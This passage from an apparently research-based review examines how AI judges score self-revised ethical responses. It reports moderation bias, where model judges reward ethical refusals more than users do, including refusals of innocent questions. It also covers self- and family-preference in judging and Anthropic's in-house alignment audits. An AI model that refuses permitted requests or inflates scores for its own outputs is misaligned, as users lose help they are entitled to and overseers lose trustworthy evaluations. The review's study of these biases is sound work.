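| Llama 3 70B | −23.2 points | −29.4 points |

Users penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both model judges penalised technical refusals more. GPT-4o's penalty for technical refusals was almost the same as users', but its penalty for ethical refusals was about 21 points smaller. Ties do not explain this gap, because Pasch ran the same regression on losses, and the gap is still 21 points when the two sets of estimates are combined so that a tie counts as half a win.

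Ethical disclaimers, where a model states a concern but still answers at least in part, had a much smaller effect. They lowered the chance of winning by 6.3 points with users and 4.9 points with GPT-4o. A critic that adds a caveat but keeps the answer therefore gains little from moderation bias compared with one that replaces the answer.

Suppose that critique turns 30% of a model's answers into ethical refusals and changes nothing else. If Pasch's estimates applied, the model's win rate would fall by 0.30 × 32.2 = 9.7 points with users and by 0.30 × 11.5 = 3.5 points with GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's bias would hide about 6 points of the loss. If critique also improved the other answers enough to add 5 points with both raters, the win rate would rise by about 1.5 points with GPT-4o but fall by nearly 5 points with users.

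The true distortion could be smaller or larger, because Pasch's estimates are correlations between types of response and votes across different models and prompts, whereas revision changes one response to one prompt. If we use the raw win rates instead of the regression, an ethical refusal loses 28 points with users and 15 with GPT-4o, and the 6-point distortion falls to about 4. With Llama's regression estimate, the distortion is less than 3 points.

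Pasch suspects that the bias comes from safety training, which teaches models to treat an ethical refusal as responsible behaviour. The study had no access to the judges' training, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, the bias matters especially for self-revision, because the same training would lead a critic to ask for refusals and a judge to reward them. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that most of the models it tested justify their refusals on ethical grounds, the kind of refusal the bias favours.

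### Newer judges

Both of Pasch's judges are now old, but newer models still show the bias. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash pick the better response in each of 27,734 pairs from three human preference datasets. The models agreed with people about 70% of the time.

The researchers trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired responses, rather than testing for a bias they already suspected. GPT-5.1 described each difference in words, and another model checked the descriptions against new examples. The researchers then estimated how much each difference changed a response's chance of winning, holding length and the other differences constant.

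People and model judges differed in how they treated responses that fulfilled a harmful or inappropriate request instead of refusing it on ethical grounds. The effect of fulfilling the request on a response's chance of winning was about 6 points lower with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than with people. For requests that were only potentially sensitive, the effect was about 4 points lower with Claude than with people, while the other two model judges were closer to people. Claude was also the only judge to penalise responses that expressed a personal stance without mentioning the limits of AI.

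These gaps are much smaller than Pasch's 21 points, but they don't show that moderation bias has shrunk, because a refusal usually differs from an answer in several ways and this method counts each difference separately.

Wedgwood and colleagues found other disagreements between people and model judges that could affect revised responses. People and all three judges preferred responses that emphasised emotions, empathy or spirituality over ones about personal growth and resilience, but people's preference was at least 7 points weaker. If a critic's feedback repeatedly makes responses more empathetic, judges like these may overrate them even when no refusals are involved.

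### Whose rating should count

Moderation bias is an error only if users' votes are the standard. A user whose request was refused has an obvious reason to vote against the refusal, and the people an answer might have harmed don't get to rate it. In the theft example, a thief might rate the draft highly, but the shopkeeper would not. Pasch doesn't take a side on who is right, but notes that refusals can protect children and other vulnerable users, or meet legal obligations. Pasch also warns that if judges reward refusals in both training and evaluation, models' preferences could come to shape their behaviour more than users' expectations do.

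People also rate the same refusal differently depending on what they are asked about it. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed this in an experiment in which 480 people in the United States gave 3,840 sets of ratings. Participants asked a chatbot neutral questions while playing a role with either a harmless or a harmful motive. For instance, someone asking how to make fire without matches might be preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence. The chatbot either answered fully or gave one of four kinds of refusal, including a "partial" answer with general information but no usable detail.

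The table shows how many points lower each refusal was rated than a full answer on a 7-point scale. The two ethical appropriateness columns are sums of coefficients from the published regression.

| Response | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness, harmless motive | Ethical appropriateness, harmful motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.5 | −3.1 | −1.7 |
| Explained refusal | −2.7 | −1.9 | −1.0 |
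| Refusal with a safer alternative | −2.7 | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| Partial answer | −1.4 | −0.7 | −0.6 |

An explained refusal lowered satisfaction far more than ratings of ethical appropriateness. A study that asks people which answer they prefer may therefore overstate their ethical objections to refusals. This could explain part of the gap between users and model judges, if users vote on whether they got what they wanted and judges consider what the model ought to have done.

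Motive also affected the ratings. Zheng, Hu and colleagues conclude from individual regression coefficients that people with harmful motives reacted more negatively to refusals. However, one variable in that regression, whether the chatbot had refused the right request, is fully determined by the motive and the response, so the separate coefficients have no unique values. Their sums do, and for ethical appropriateness they show that refusals were rated less far below full answers when the motive was harmful. For an explained refusal, the gap was about half as large.

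Even when asked to play malicious users, participants rated the full answer as more appropriate than the refusal. This is weak evidence that people approve of harmful help, because the questions were neutral and the researchers had checked that the full answers contained nothing harmful. Participants may also have found it hard to stay in a malicious role. The result better supports the conclusion that a user's rating of a refusal, even an explicitly ethical one, does not reliably show whether the refusal was justified.

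The same study found that automated scorers undervalue partial answers, the kind of refusal people mind least. Five preference models and GPT-4o scored the same kinds of response and often ranked partial answers last among the refusals. Several of the scorers ranked direct refusals first when the prompt stated a harmful motive. If a critic replaced a direct refusal with safe general information, people would probably see an improvement, but a judge that scores this way could give the revision a lower score. The measured gain can therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether revision adds refusals or softens them.

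Human and model ratings of sensitive responses sometimes agree. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI moved away from training models either to answer fully or to refuse. During training, the reward for each response to a sensitive request is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, both between 0 and 1. A fairly helpful and entirely safe response might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, while a more helpful but riskier one might score 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives, as well as doing what the user asked.

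Both human reviewers and automated graders found that this training made models more helpful, and safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes. The agreement is encouraging, but the ratings still depend on OpenAI's policy for what counts as safe and on its definition of helpfulness, which determines how much credit a good refusal gets.

Ratings of everyday conversations have another weakness as a standard for ethical responses. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) compared two collections of human opinion. In one, annotators explained why they preferred one response to another, mostly citing directness and correct answers. In the other, before talking to any model, people described the principles AI should follow, and they mentioned safety, fairness and tone much more often. Bell and colleagues argue that ordinary conversations give people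 little occasion to express concern about safety, because dangerous requests are rare and models already avoid many harmful answers.

The comparison suggests that votes like those on Chatbot Arena, where fewer than 3% of the responses in Pasch's data were ethical refusals, are a poor guide to what people want a model to do in the most serious cases. It does not show that anyone votes against their own principles, because different people answered different questions in the two collections.

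Some human preference data may not measure the quality of advice. Wedgwood and colleagues also compared GPT-5.1's choices with preferences drawn from Reddit threads on legal and academic questions. The two agreed only about 30% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. GPT-5.1 chose more cautious advice about lawsuits and surveillance technology than the Reddit users did, and longer, more formal academic advice. But agreement that far below chance casts doubt on the Reddit preferences as a reference label. Readers may have rewarded jokes, brevity or early replies, for example.

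Separating warranted refusals from unwarranted ones can make progress without settling whose values are right. A judge that favours warranted refusals may be accounting for a benefit that the user's vote leaves out. If it equally favours refusals of innocent questions, it is wrong by almost any standard. Pasch did not separate the two kinds of refusal.

In the newer results, GPT-5.1 differed from human preferences mainly on requests described as harmful or inappropriate, and stayed closer to them on requests that were merely sensitive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured refusals more in both cases. This suggests that GPT-5.1's preference for refusals is easier to defend, but the evidence is limited because GPT-5.1 itself wrote the descriptions that distinguish the two kinds of request.

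### Agreeing for different reasons

People and a model judge may reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) collected verdicts and reasons for 500 short moral scenarios. Seven language models and three annotators, drawn from a pool of five, judged each scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority of annotators on 88% to 89% of verdicts, and the annotators agreed with one another on 88%.

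For two types of scenario, annotators and models could also choose from ten moral principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth or keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues compared these choices using Jaccard overlap:

overlap = number of principles both raters chose / number of principles either rater chose

If one rater cites harm and respect, and another cites harm and promise-keeping, they share one of the three principles cited, so their overlap is 0.33.

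| Type of scenario | Two people | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongdoing | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Excuses for neglecting a duty | 0.27 | 0.24 |

People and models overlap little in their reasons, but two people don't overlap much more, so most of this disagreement would remain if another person replaced the model. The models also departed from people in a consistent direction, which is better evidence of a difference.

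The difference was clearest for excuses. Annotators most often classified an excuse as irrelevant to the duty (38%), while the three leading models most often classified it as morally wrong (57%). In one scenario, a driver who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth gives the excuse that the car is stolen. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators called it irrelevant, since stealing a car does not cancel the toll, but every model called it morally wrong, which is a judgment about the theft rather than about whether the driver still has to pay.

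Machidon and colleagues do not treat the human majority view as moral truth, and their five annotators share a broadly Central European background. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. The models judged short scenarios rather than chatbot responses.

Still, the distinction exposes a weakness in validating a judge by its agreement with human labels, as the most reassuring studies do. Suppose people reject a set of drafts because the drafts don't answer the user's question, and the judge rejects the same drafts because they don't condemn the user's conduct. The judge and the people agree on every draft. The drafts are then revised using the critic's feedback, which adds condemnation but still leaves the question unanswered. The judge now approves the responses, and people still reject them. Every draft had both faults and revision fixed only one, so the judge's accuracy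 on the drafts didn't show that it would be wrong about the revisions.

Preference models can also learn to reward the wrong feature of a response, because they usually learn from people's choices without their reasons. Bell and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one response, the assistant apologises for not speaking the language and asks the user to rephrase in English. In the other, it says it is there to engage in positive, respectful and ethical conversations, then asks what the unfamiliar words mean. The annotator preferred the second response because the first sounded snarky and dismissive. A model trained only on the choice could instead learn to reward the sentence about ethical conversations, the kind of sentence an ethical critic might well add to a draft.

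## Whether judges from other developers are independent

Pasch found that GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, which come from different companies, both judged ethical refusals more favorably than users did. Replacing one judge with the other would have changed the size of the error but not its direction.

### One set of revisions, two judges

In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could revise their answers using laws instead of a constitution. Gemini 2.5 Flash first sorted prompts into five areas of French criminal law, such as fraud and discrimination. A model then answered each prompt, criticised its answer against the relevant articles of the penal code and rewrote it once. For comparison, the same model also put its answer through four rounds of Anthropic's constitutional method. The 1,000 prompts disguised their harmful purpose because Gemini no longer gave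 harmful answers to openly harmful questions.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both judged the results, which allows a comparison of a model's verdict on its own revisions with a competitor's on the same text. The table shows the share of responses that each judge labeled harmful before and after revision, with the drop in percentage points.

| Model revising its answers | Method | GPT-5 as judge | Gemini as judge |
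|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Constitutional | 62.3% → 14.5% (47.8) | 66.3% → 19.2% (47.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Statutory | 62.3% → 3.6% (58.7) | 66.3% → 9.4% (56.9) |
| Mistral 7B | Constitutional | 80.6% → 29.5% (51.1) | 94.1% → 42.8% (51.3) |
| Mistral 7B | Statutory | 80.6% → 21.8% (58.8) | 94.1% → 30.3% (63.8) |
| Qwen 30B | Constitutional | 57.3% → 14.9% (42.4) | 66.0% → 19.2% (46.8) |
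| Qwen 30B | Statutory | 57.3% → 5.0% (52.3) | 66.0% → 6.8% (59.2) |

Gemini found more harm than GPT-5 did in Gemini's own drafts and revisions. With both methods, it also reported a slightly smaller gain from revision than GPT-5 did. It should have reported a larger gain if it had favoured its own revisions over its own drafts. Gemini reported larger gains than GPT-5 mainly for Qwen's revisions and Mistral's statutory revisions, which Gemini had not written.

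This is some of the best evidence that a model can measure the gain from its own revisions about as well as a competitor can. Gemini may still favour its own text in general, and its ratings of the drafts give slight evidence of this. It called more drafts harmful than GPT-5 did, by 4 percentage points for its own drafts, 9 for Qwen's and 13.5 for Mistral's. But Mistral's drafts may simply have contained more borderline cases.

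The two judges' agreement doesn't show that either was right, because people did not score the final responses. Delage and colleagues had people check how Gemini sorted 278 of the prompts and regularly read the judges' reasoning. Reading that reasoning is a weaker check than rating the responses independently, since raters in Zheng and colleagues' study often called a verdict reasonable even when it contradicted their own.

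The figures after revision are also ambiguous. The judges were supposed to give each revision two marks, one for whether it was still harmful and one that also penalised evasive or useless answers. In all twelve results, the share marked harmful and the share that passed the second test add up to exactly 100%. Either the judges never found a harmless answer too evasive to pass, or one figure was calculated from the other. If one was calculated from the other, the revisions counted as harmful may include some that were harmless but useless, in which case the true gain in safety would be larger than the table shows.

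The comparison between the two methods is more open to circularity than the gains are. According to Delage and colleagues, Gemini tended to reward legal grounding and educational explanations. The critique prompt had asked for the relevant articles, and the revision prompt for an educational tone. Gemini put the statutory method ahead by 10 to 13 points, depending on the model. GPT-5 put it ahead by 8 to 11, so a preference specific to Gemini could explain only a small part of the lead.

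A preference that both judges share could explain more. In one verdict, GPT-5 also credited the statutory response for raising legal concerns. The statutory prompt told the model to leave out anything that could encourage harm, even in fiction, which alone might have made its revisions safer than the constitutional method's.

The gains of 42 points or more are probably mostly real, because both judges would have to pass nearly half of all the revisions by mistake for the whole gain to be false. A shared preference could much more easily produce the 10-point difference between the methods.

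### Separate errors and shared errors

A panel of judges averages out the errors that differ from judge to judge. It does nothing about the errors they have in common:

panel's error = shared error + (sum of the separate errors ÷ number of judges)

Suppose revisions are no better than drafts, but every judge overrates the reassuring phrases added in response to the critique, which raises the measured gain by 0.6 points. Each judge also has its own error.

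| Judge | Shared error | Separate error | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | +0.5 | 1.1 |
| B | +0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | +0.6 | +0.1 | 0.7 |
| D | +0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average | +0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The separate errors cancel exactly in this example, but usually averaging only shrinks them. If one judge's separate error is typically 0.4, the average of these errors is typically 0.2 for four judges and 0.04 for a hundred. The shared error stays at 0.6 however many judges are added, so the average score from a hundred judges would still show an improvement of about 0.6 when there was none.

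Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people served as the reference label for each pair. Kohli then calculated the correlation between the errors of every two judges and converted the average into a number of effective votes:

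effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Here k is the number of judges. Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are uncorrelated and as one vote if they always err together. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. At this correlation, the number cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however many judges are added. Two judges would count as 1.4 votes, so if the errors of GPT-5 and Gemini were this correlated in the statutory experiment, the second judge would have added less than half an independent vote.

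The nine-judge panel was 72.0% accurate, almost the same as its best member, at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of these, or 9.1%. With independent errors, the rate of unanimous mistakes would have been about 0.02%.

Choosing judges from different developers made little difference. The average correlation was 0.389 between judges from different families and about 0.44 between judges from the same family. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the number of effective votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the judges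 to reason step by step also lowered it, to 1.94.

Better ways of combining the votes did not help much either. Kohli tried giving more weight to accurate judges and estimating each judge's pattern of errors. Across four datasets, the consistently effective methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. On two other sets of sentence pairs, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but a developer needs labelled examples to identify that judge.

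Some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers, since people often disagreed about the sentences. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes. The result was similar (1.99 effective votes) when the judges picked the better of two responses on a standard test of preference judgements. By a rough estimate, ten people have four to six effective votes on the sentence tasks.

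The number of effective votes also doesn't detect a constant bias shared by all judges, because it only measures whether they go wrong on the same items. If every judge overrated every revision by the same 0.6 points, the correlation between their errors would not change, but the panel's scores would still be 0.6 points too high.

### What judges agree on

Judges may agree with each other because they all recognise quality, or because they share preferences that people don't have. To tell these apart, researchers can compare agreement between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person.

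Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) made this three-way comparison in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, a study of 42 judges that included several trained versions of the same models. The comparison used five of the judges, among them GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The judges and three people each rated 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The questions were not about ethics, though some called for cultural or personal judgement. The first three columns of figures are average correlations between individual raters.

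| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Estimated match between the shared views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.67 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.83 |

On linguistic acceptability, judges agreed with each other as much as people did. If judges and people were all measuring the same thing with separate random errors, a judge and a person should correlate at about √(0.356 × 0.357), or 0.36. The actual correlation is 0.207, or 58% of that. This ratio, shown in the last column, estimates how closely the judges' shared view matches people's shared view. A ratio of 1 would mean that judges and people differed only by random error.

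Task quality was the only criterion raters could check, because it asked whether an answer met the stated requirements. On task quality, agreement between a judge and a person was 88% as high as agreement between two people, compared with 58% and 66% on the other two criteria. Ethical responses usually involve both checkable and uncheckable criteria.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether averaging more judges would close the gap. They report angles between sets of ratings, which convert to approximate correlations. On linguistic acceptability, one judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.25 with the average ratings of two people, and the average of five judges reached 0.38. They extrapolate that an unlimited number of such judges would reach 0.40, while a third person reached 0.43. For hallucinations, the unlimited panel would reach 0.43 and the third person 0.44. But on task quality,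 two judges were enough to do better than the third person.

Averaging helped a good deal, but even an infinitely large panel of models would predict people's ratings slightly less well than one more person could. The difference between judge-to-judge and judge-to-person agreement also varied by language, and was large in Bengali (0.227) but close to zero in Telugu (0.005).

In another part of the study, judges chose the better of two medical answers in three of the languages. They agreed with each other at κ = 0.445 but with the humans at only 0.128. The researchers had merged the human ratings into a single set, so we can't tell how well people would have agreed among themselves, which makes this seemingly worse result hard to interpret.

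### Family preference

Judges from the critic's own model family are the most likely to share its preferences, but a judge may also prefer its family's answers because they are better. To separate favouritism from quality, *Who Judges Matters* had judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare the same answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. It measured family preference as how much more support a family's answers got from their own judge than from the other three.

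Qwen's answers got 62.0% of the possible support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, a difference of 7.6 points. Yi's answers were the weakest, with 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, also a difference of 7.6 points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would have put the bias at 16 points for Qwen and about zero for Yi, but that comparison mostly reflects the higher quality of Qwen's answers.

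The average preference was 6.7 points, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. It did not shrink when the analysis accounted for human preferences on a smaller sample. The judges changed their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the answers swapped places. Those pairs counted as ties, so the true preference could be larger. The preference was 21 points among pairs with consistent verdicts, but those pairs may not be representative.

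A preference of this size can change which candidate wins. When one judge on a panel came from the same family as one of the two candidates, the panel reached a different outcome from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Like self-preference, this preference matters most when a developer compares its revised model with a competitor's rather than with its own drafts.

Family preference also appears when judges answer narrow yes-or-no questions. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models check one another's answers against individual criteria. When a response had failed a criterion, they measured how often the judge wrongly passed it. The table shows this rate for other models in the judge's family divided by the rate for unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no family preference.

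| Judge | Following instructions | Writing code | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.16 | 11.91 | 1.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.10 | 1.62 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.72 |

The bias appears even on the first two kinds of criterion, which a program could verify, so clear standards alone don't remove it. GPT-5 judged 97% of the code criteria correctly, which makes its figure of 11.91 less alarming than it looks. The mistake was rare, but much more common when the code came from a related model. Several of the small differences in the first column could be due to chance.

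The medical criteria are closest to ethical advice, since they cover matters such as tone and when to send someone to emergency care. On these criteria, GPT-5 was more lenient towards the model from its own family, while Claude and Llama were stricter with theirs. These results are the least certain because the reference labels came from a majority vote of five models, one from each family. Mukherjee and colleagues found no family preference in their medical data, though they could test only two families. A developer therefore can't assume that a related judge will be lenient, or know how lenient it will be.

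Pombal and colleagues also tested whether a majority vote among five judges, the largest from each model family, would remove the bias. On code, GPT-5 as the only judge was 20 times as likely to mark a failed criterion as passed in its own answers as in those of unrelated models. With the five-judge vote, the ratio fell to 4. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so every wrong pass needed votes from at least two judges from other companies. Those judges must have made some of the same mistakes, perhaps because the faults in GPT-5's answers are harder to spot.

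A further test supports the same conclusion. On criteria that every model had failed, the right verdict is always "fail", so judges can agree beyond chance only by passing the same bad answers. The five judges did agree beyond chance, scoring 0.31 for instructions and 0.15 for code on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score for instructions is based on only 60 sets of verdicts.

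The reason panels work is less clear. Pombal and colleagues mainly credit accurate judges, then a variety of model families. But their analysis doesn't show that either reduces a panel's error. It predicts the average bias of the individual members, not the bias of the panel's vote, and it associates higher accuracy with more bias.

### A shared idea of a good assistant

Shared preferences could come from training that teaches models from different companies much the same idea of good behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, offers a hint of this. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered questionnaires about their own habits, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers. Then 151 people and three model judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated samples of what the models wrote. No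 model judge rated a model from its own developer.

One of the five traits was responsiveness, meaning roughly how well a model adapts to the user, organises its answers and engages with the request. Models that described themselves as more responsive tended to get higher ratings from the judges (r = 0.53), but the correlation with people's ratings was weak (r = 0.18), even though the judges and people agreed fairly well (r = 0.59). Differences in length and formatting did not explain the link. One possible reason is that models describe themselves according to an ideal of the helpful assistant, and judges give higher ratings to writing that fits the same ideal.

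The evidence is weak. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was barely statistically significant, and Contreras did not correct for testing five traits. If a single underlying quality explained all three sets of scores, self-descriptions and human ratings should have a correlation of at least 0.53 × 0.59, or 0.31. The observed 0.18 is below that minimum, but with 25 models the gap could be due to chance.

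The other traits did not show the same pattern. For verbosity, self-descriptions agreed more with the human ratings (0.40) than with the judges' (0.20). Guardedness, which covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests, is the trait most relevant to ethical refusals. People and judges agreed most on it (0.63), and self-descriptions matched neither. This agreement is about recognising caution, though, and Pasch found that people and models differ in how they value it.

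### Developers judging their own models

Developers also use their own models as judges in the safety reports they publish. Anthropic's reports include an automated behavioural audit, in which one model tests the target model in difficult scenarios and another scores the conversations. According to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical reading published in 2026, the audit of Opus 4.8 used two versions of Claude for these roles, Claude Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 trained only to be helpful. The audit ran about 2,600 sessions.

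Part of the audit directly concerns ethical conduct because it measures how well the model follows its constitution. *Constitutional Adherence*, an unofficial summary of the method, describes an investigator model that covers 40 areas where following the constitution means acting differently from a generally well-behaved model. Scores on each of 15 dimensions range from −3, for a clear violation, to +3. Opus 4.8 had the best result of any Claude model on eight of them. Anthropic later reported particularly high adherence for Claude Opus 5.

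The UK's AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, checked some of the findings on Opus 4.8 by running similar evaluations on a smaller set of scenarios, and each added tests of its own. Their work is evidence about how the model behaves, but it doesn't show whether Claude's scores were too generous. Having people, or another developer's model, score the same conversations would show that.

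On the critical reading, evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions. How much this matters depends on the claim. When a Claude judge compares two Claude models, any preference for Claude's style largely cancels out, though the judge may still favour the version most like itself. The preference does not cancel out when the claim is that a model's behaviour is good in absolute terms.

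When a test covers areas where the constitution departs from ordinary good behaviour, a judge that rewarded what most models like would mark down some of the right answers. Preferences shared by models from different companies are therefore less likely to raise the score. The method is more vulnerable to misreadings of the constitution that the judge and the model under test share because both are Claude models.

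Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has sections on the audit's potential blind spots and on self-recognition bias, and includes Claude's own review of the alignment assessment. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house and used outside testers for some. The audit found slightly more misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5.1 than in Opus 5. As in the test by Ahmed and colleagues, an unfavourable result from a related judge is more informative than a favourable one.

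In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, rather than to a change in the audit's scores.

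## Designs for an independent evaluation

Using a judge from another developer removes the preferences specific to one model but not those that many models share. A developer who wants to know whether revision helped therefore needs several precautions, each aimed at a different error.

### Deciding what to measure

Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's messages without the partner noticing. The draft explains how, while the revision declines and suggests talking to the partner instead. The revision probably follows the developer's constitution better and does less harm to the partner, but it gives the user less of what they wanted. A judge told to pick the "better" response has to weigh these effects, and may weigh them as the critic did. Asking separately about adherence, harm and helpfulness removes this unstated weighting, though the judge can still answer each question wrongly.

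Crayton advises researchers to write down, before seeing results, the label they will count, the two conditions, the population of prompts and the largest judge error they will tolerate. This stops them from reporting whichever measure happened to improve.

Writing down the conditions can also reveal comparisons that no correction can fix. One of Crayton's follow-up prompts allowed models to answer as if an invented film or city existed, so an answer counted as an unsupported claim could just be following the prompt. The same problem would arise if a revision prompt included an instruction to answer as a counsellor and the draft prompt did not. The measured gain would then mix the effects of the critique and the role.

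Researchers should also fix the judge's model, prompt and scale in advance. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten judge models under several prompts and scales. When the models rated how toxic or how positive sentences were, changing the scale moved a judge's average error by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When they marked answers right or wrong, accuracy barely depended on the design, but the share of errors that were too lenient differed by up to 56 percentage points between models.

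### Keeping the final judge out of the loop

The model that produces the published score should not have written critiques, labelled training preferences or selected a checkpoint. In Zhang's 2025 study, GPT-4o chose the training preferences, so a different judge should have graded harm. The final evaluation prompts should also be new, because a system can fit both particular prompts and a particular judge.

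Developers can break this separation without changing any model's role. If they rewrite the critique prompt after seeing the final judge's scores and then use the same judge to score the new revisions, that judge has influenced the revisions it is scoring.

Using one judge to select a checkpoint and another to evaluate it removes only the part of the error that the judges don't share. If the first judge's average error varies between ten equally good checkpoints with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, it will overrate the highest-scoring one by about 0.31 points on average. A second judge with unrelated errors would not overrate that checkpoint on average. If the second judge's errors vary as much as the first's and have a correlation of 0.4 with them, it will still overrate the checkpoint by about 0.12 points on average.

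### Comparing four versions of each answer

Evaluators can add two more versions of each answer to the draft and the self-revision. They can then test whether the critique helped or any rewrite would have scored higher, and whether the judge prefers its own text or revised text in general. Comparing only drafts and self-revisions cannot answer either question.

In one design, model A drafts, criticises and revises the answers. Model B revises the same drafts, and A also rewrites them under the same instructions but without a critique. A and a third model, C, which wrote none of the text, then each score every version out of 10.

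| Version | Score from A | Score from C |
|---|---|---|
| A's draft | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| A's rewrite without a critique | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| A's self-revision | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| B's revision of A's draft | 6.8 | 6.3 |

C scored the self-revised response 1.4 points higher than the draft and a rewrite made without a critique 1.2 points higher, so the critique added only 0.2 points.

A's self-preference is a difference between two differences:

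self-preference = (A's score for its self-revision − A's score for B's revision) − (C's score for A's self-revision − C's score for B's revision)

The estimated bias is (7.6 − 6.8) − (6.4 − 6.3) = 0.7 points. A's general tendency to score high cancels out because it raises both of A's scores, and the difference between C's scores estimates the real difference in quality. With A's scores alone, higher scores for better answers would look like bias. *Who Judges Matters* avoided this problem by comparing different judges on the same answers.

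The gain is 1.8 points by A's scores and 1.4 by C's, so A's self-preference inflates the gain by 0.4 points. This is less than the full self-preference of 0.7 points because the other 0.3 also raised A's score for its own draft, and it cancels out when the draft's score is subtracted from the revision's.

Both judges score every version for every prompt, so researchers can calculate these differences for each prompt and use a paired t-test to check whether the average difference could be due to chance, as Roytburg and colleagues did for excess preference. A paraphrase of the draft is a useful fifth version because Xu and colleagues found that models often scored paraphrases as improvements. If the paraphrase scores higher than the draft, that would suggest that part of the gain for revisions comes from rewording alone.

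This crossed design does not remove preferences that A and C share. These cancel out of the self-preference estimate but still affect the gain measured with each judge. C might also favour B's text, for example because B and C come from the same developer, which would make A's self-preference look larger than it is. Adding judges from several developers would reveal this bias.

### Hiding authorship and controlling form

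Judges and human raters should see only the user's request and the final response, in a new conversation. Researchers should delete any trace of the revision process, such as an opening line that offers "a gentler version" or apologises for an earlier reply. Removing names does not fully hide authorship, since GPT-4 could often recognise its own summaries. To check whether the revision is still recognisable, researchers can ask some raters to guess which response it is. If they guess better than chance, recognising the revision could still affect their ratings.

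Telling judges which model wrote each answer would not make them neutral. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which large models favoured their own answers less once they saw the real model names, while smaller models favoured theirs more.

The order in which responses appear affects pairwise comparisons. In *Who Judges Matters*, the judges chose the first response 77.8% of the time, so always showing the revision first would have been enough to make revisions look much better than drafts. Randomising the order spreads this effect evenly over drafts and revisions. Showing every pair in both orders cancels the effect within each pair, but verdicts that flip then count as ties, which can hide real preferences.

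To control for length, researchers can ask every reviser to stay close to the draft's length, or adjust for length in a regression. *Who Judges Matters* adjusted for both length and similarity of style, and family preference did not shrink. However, its style measure compared the overall meaning and manner of two texts, so it could miss specific habits such as using lists or hedging.

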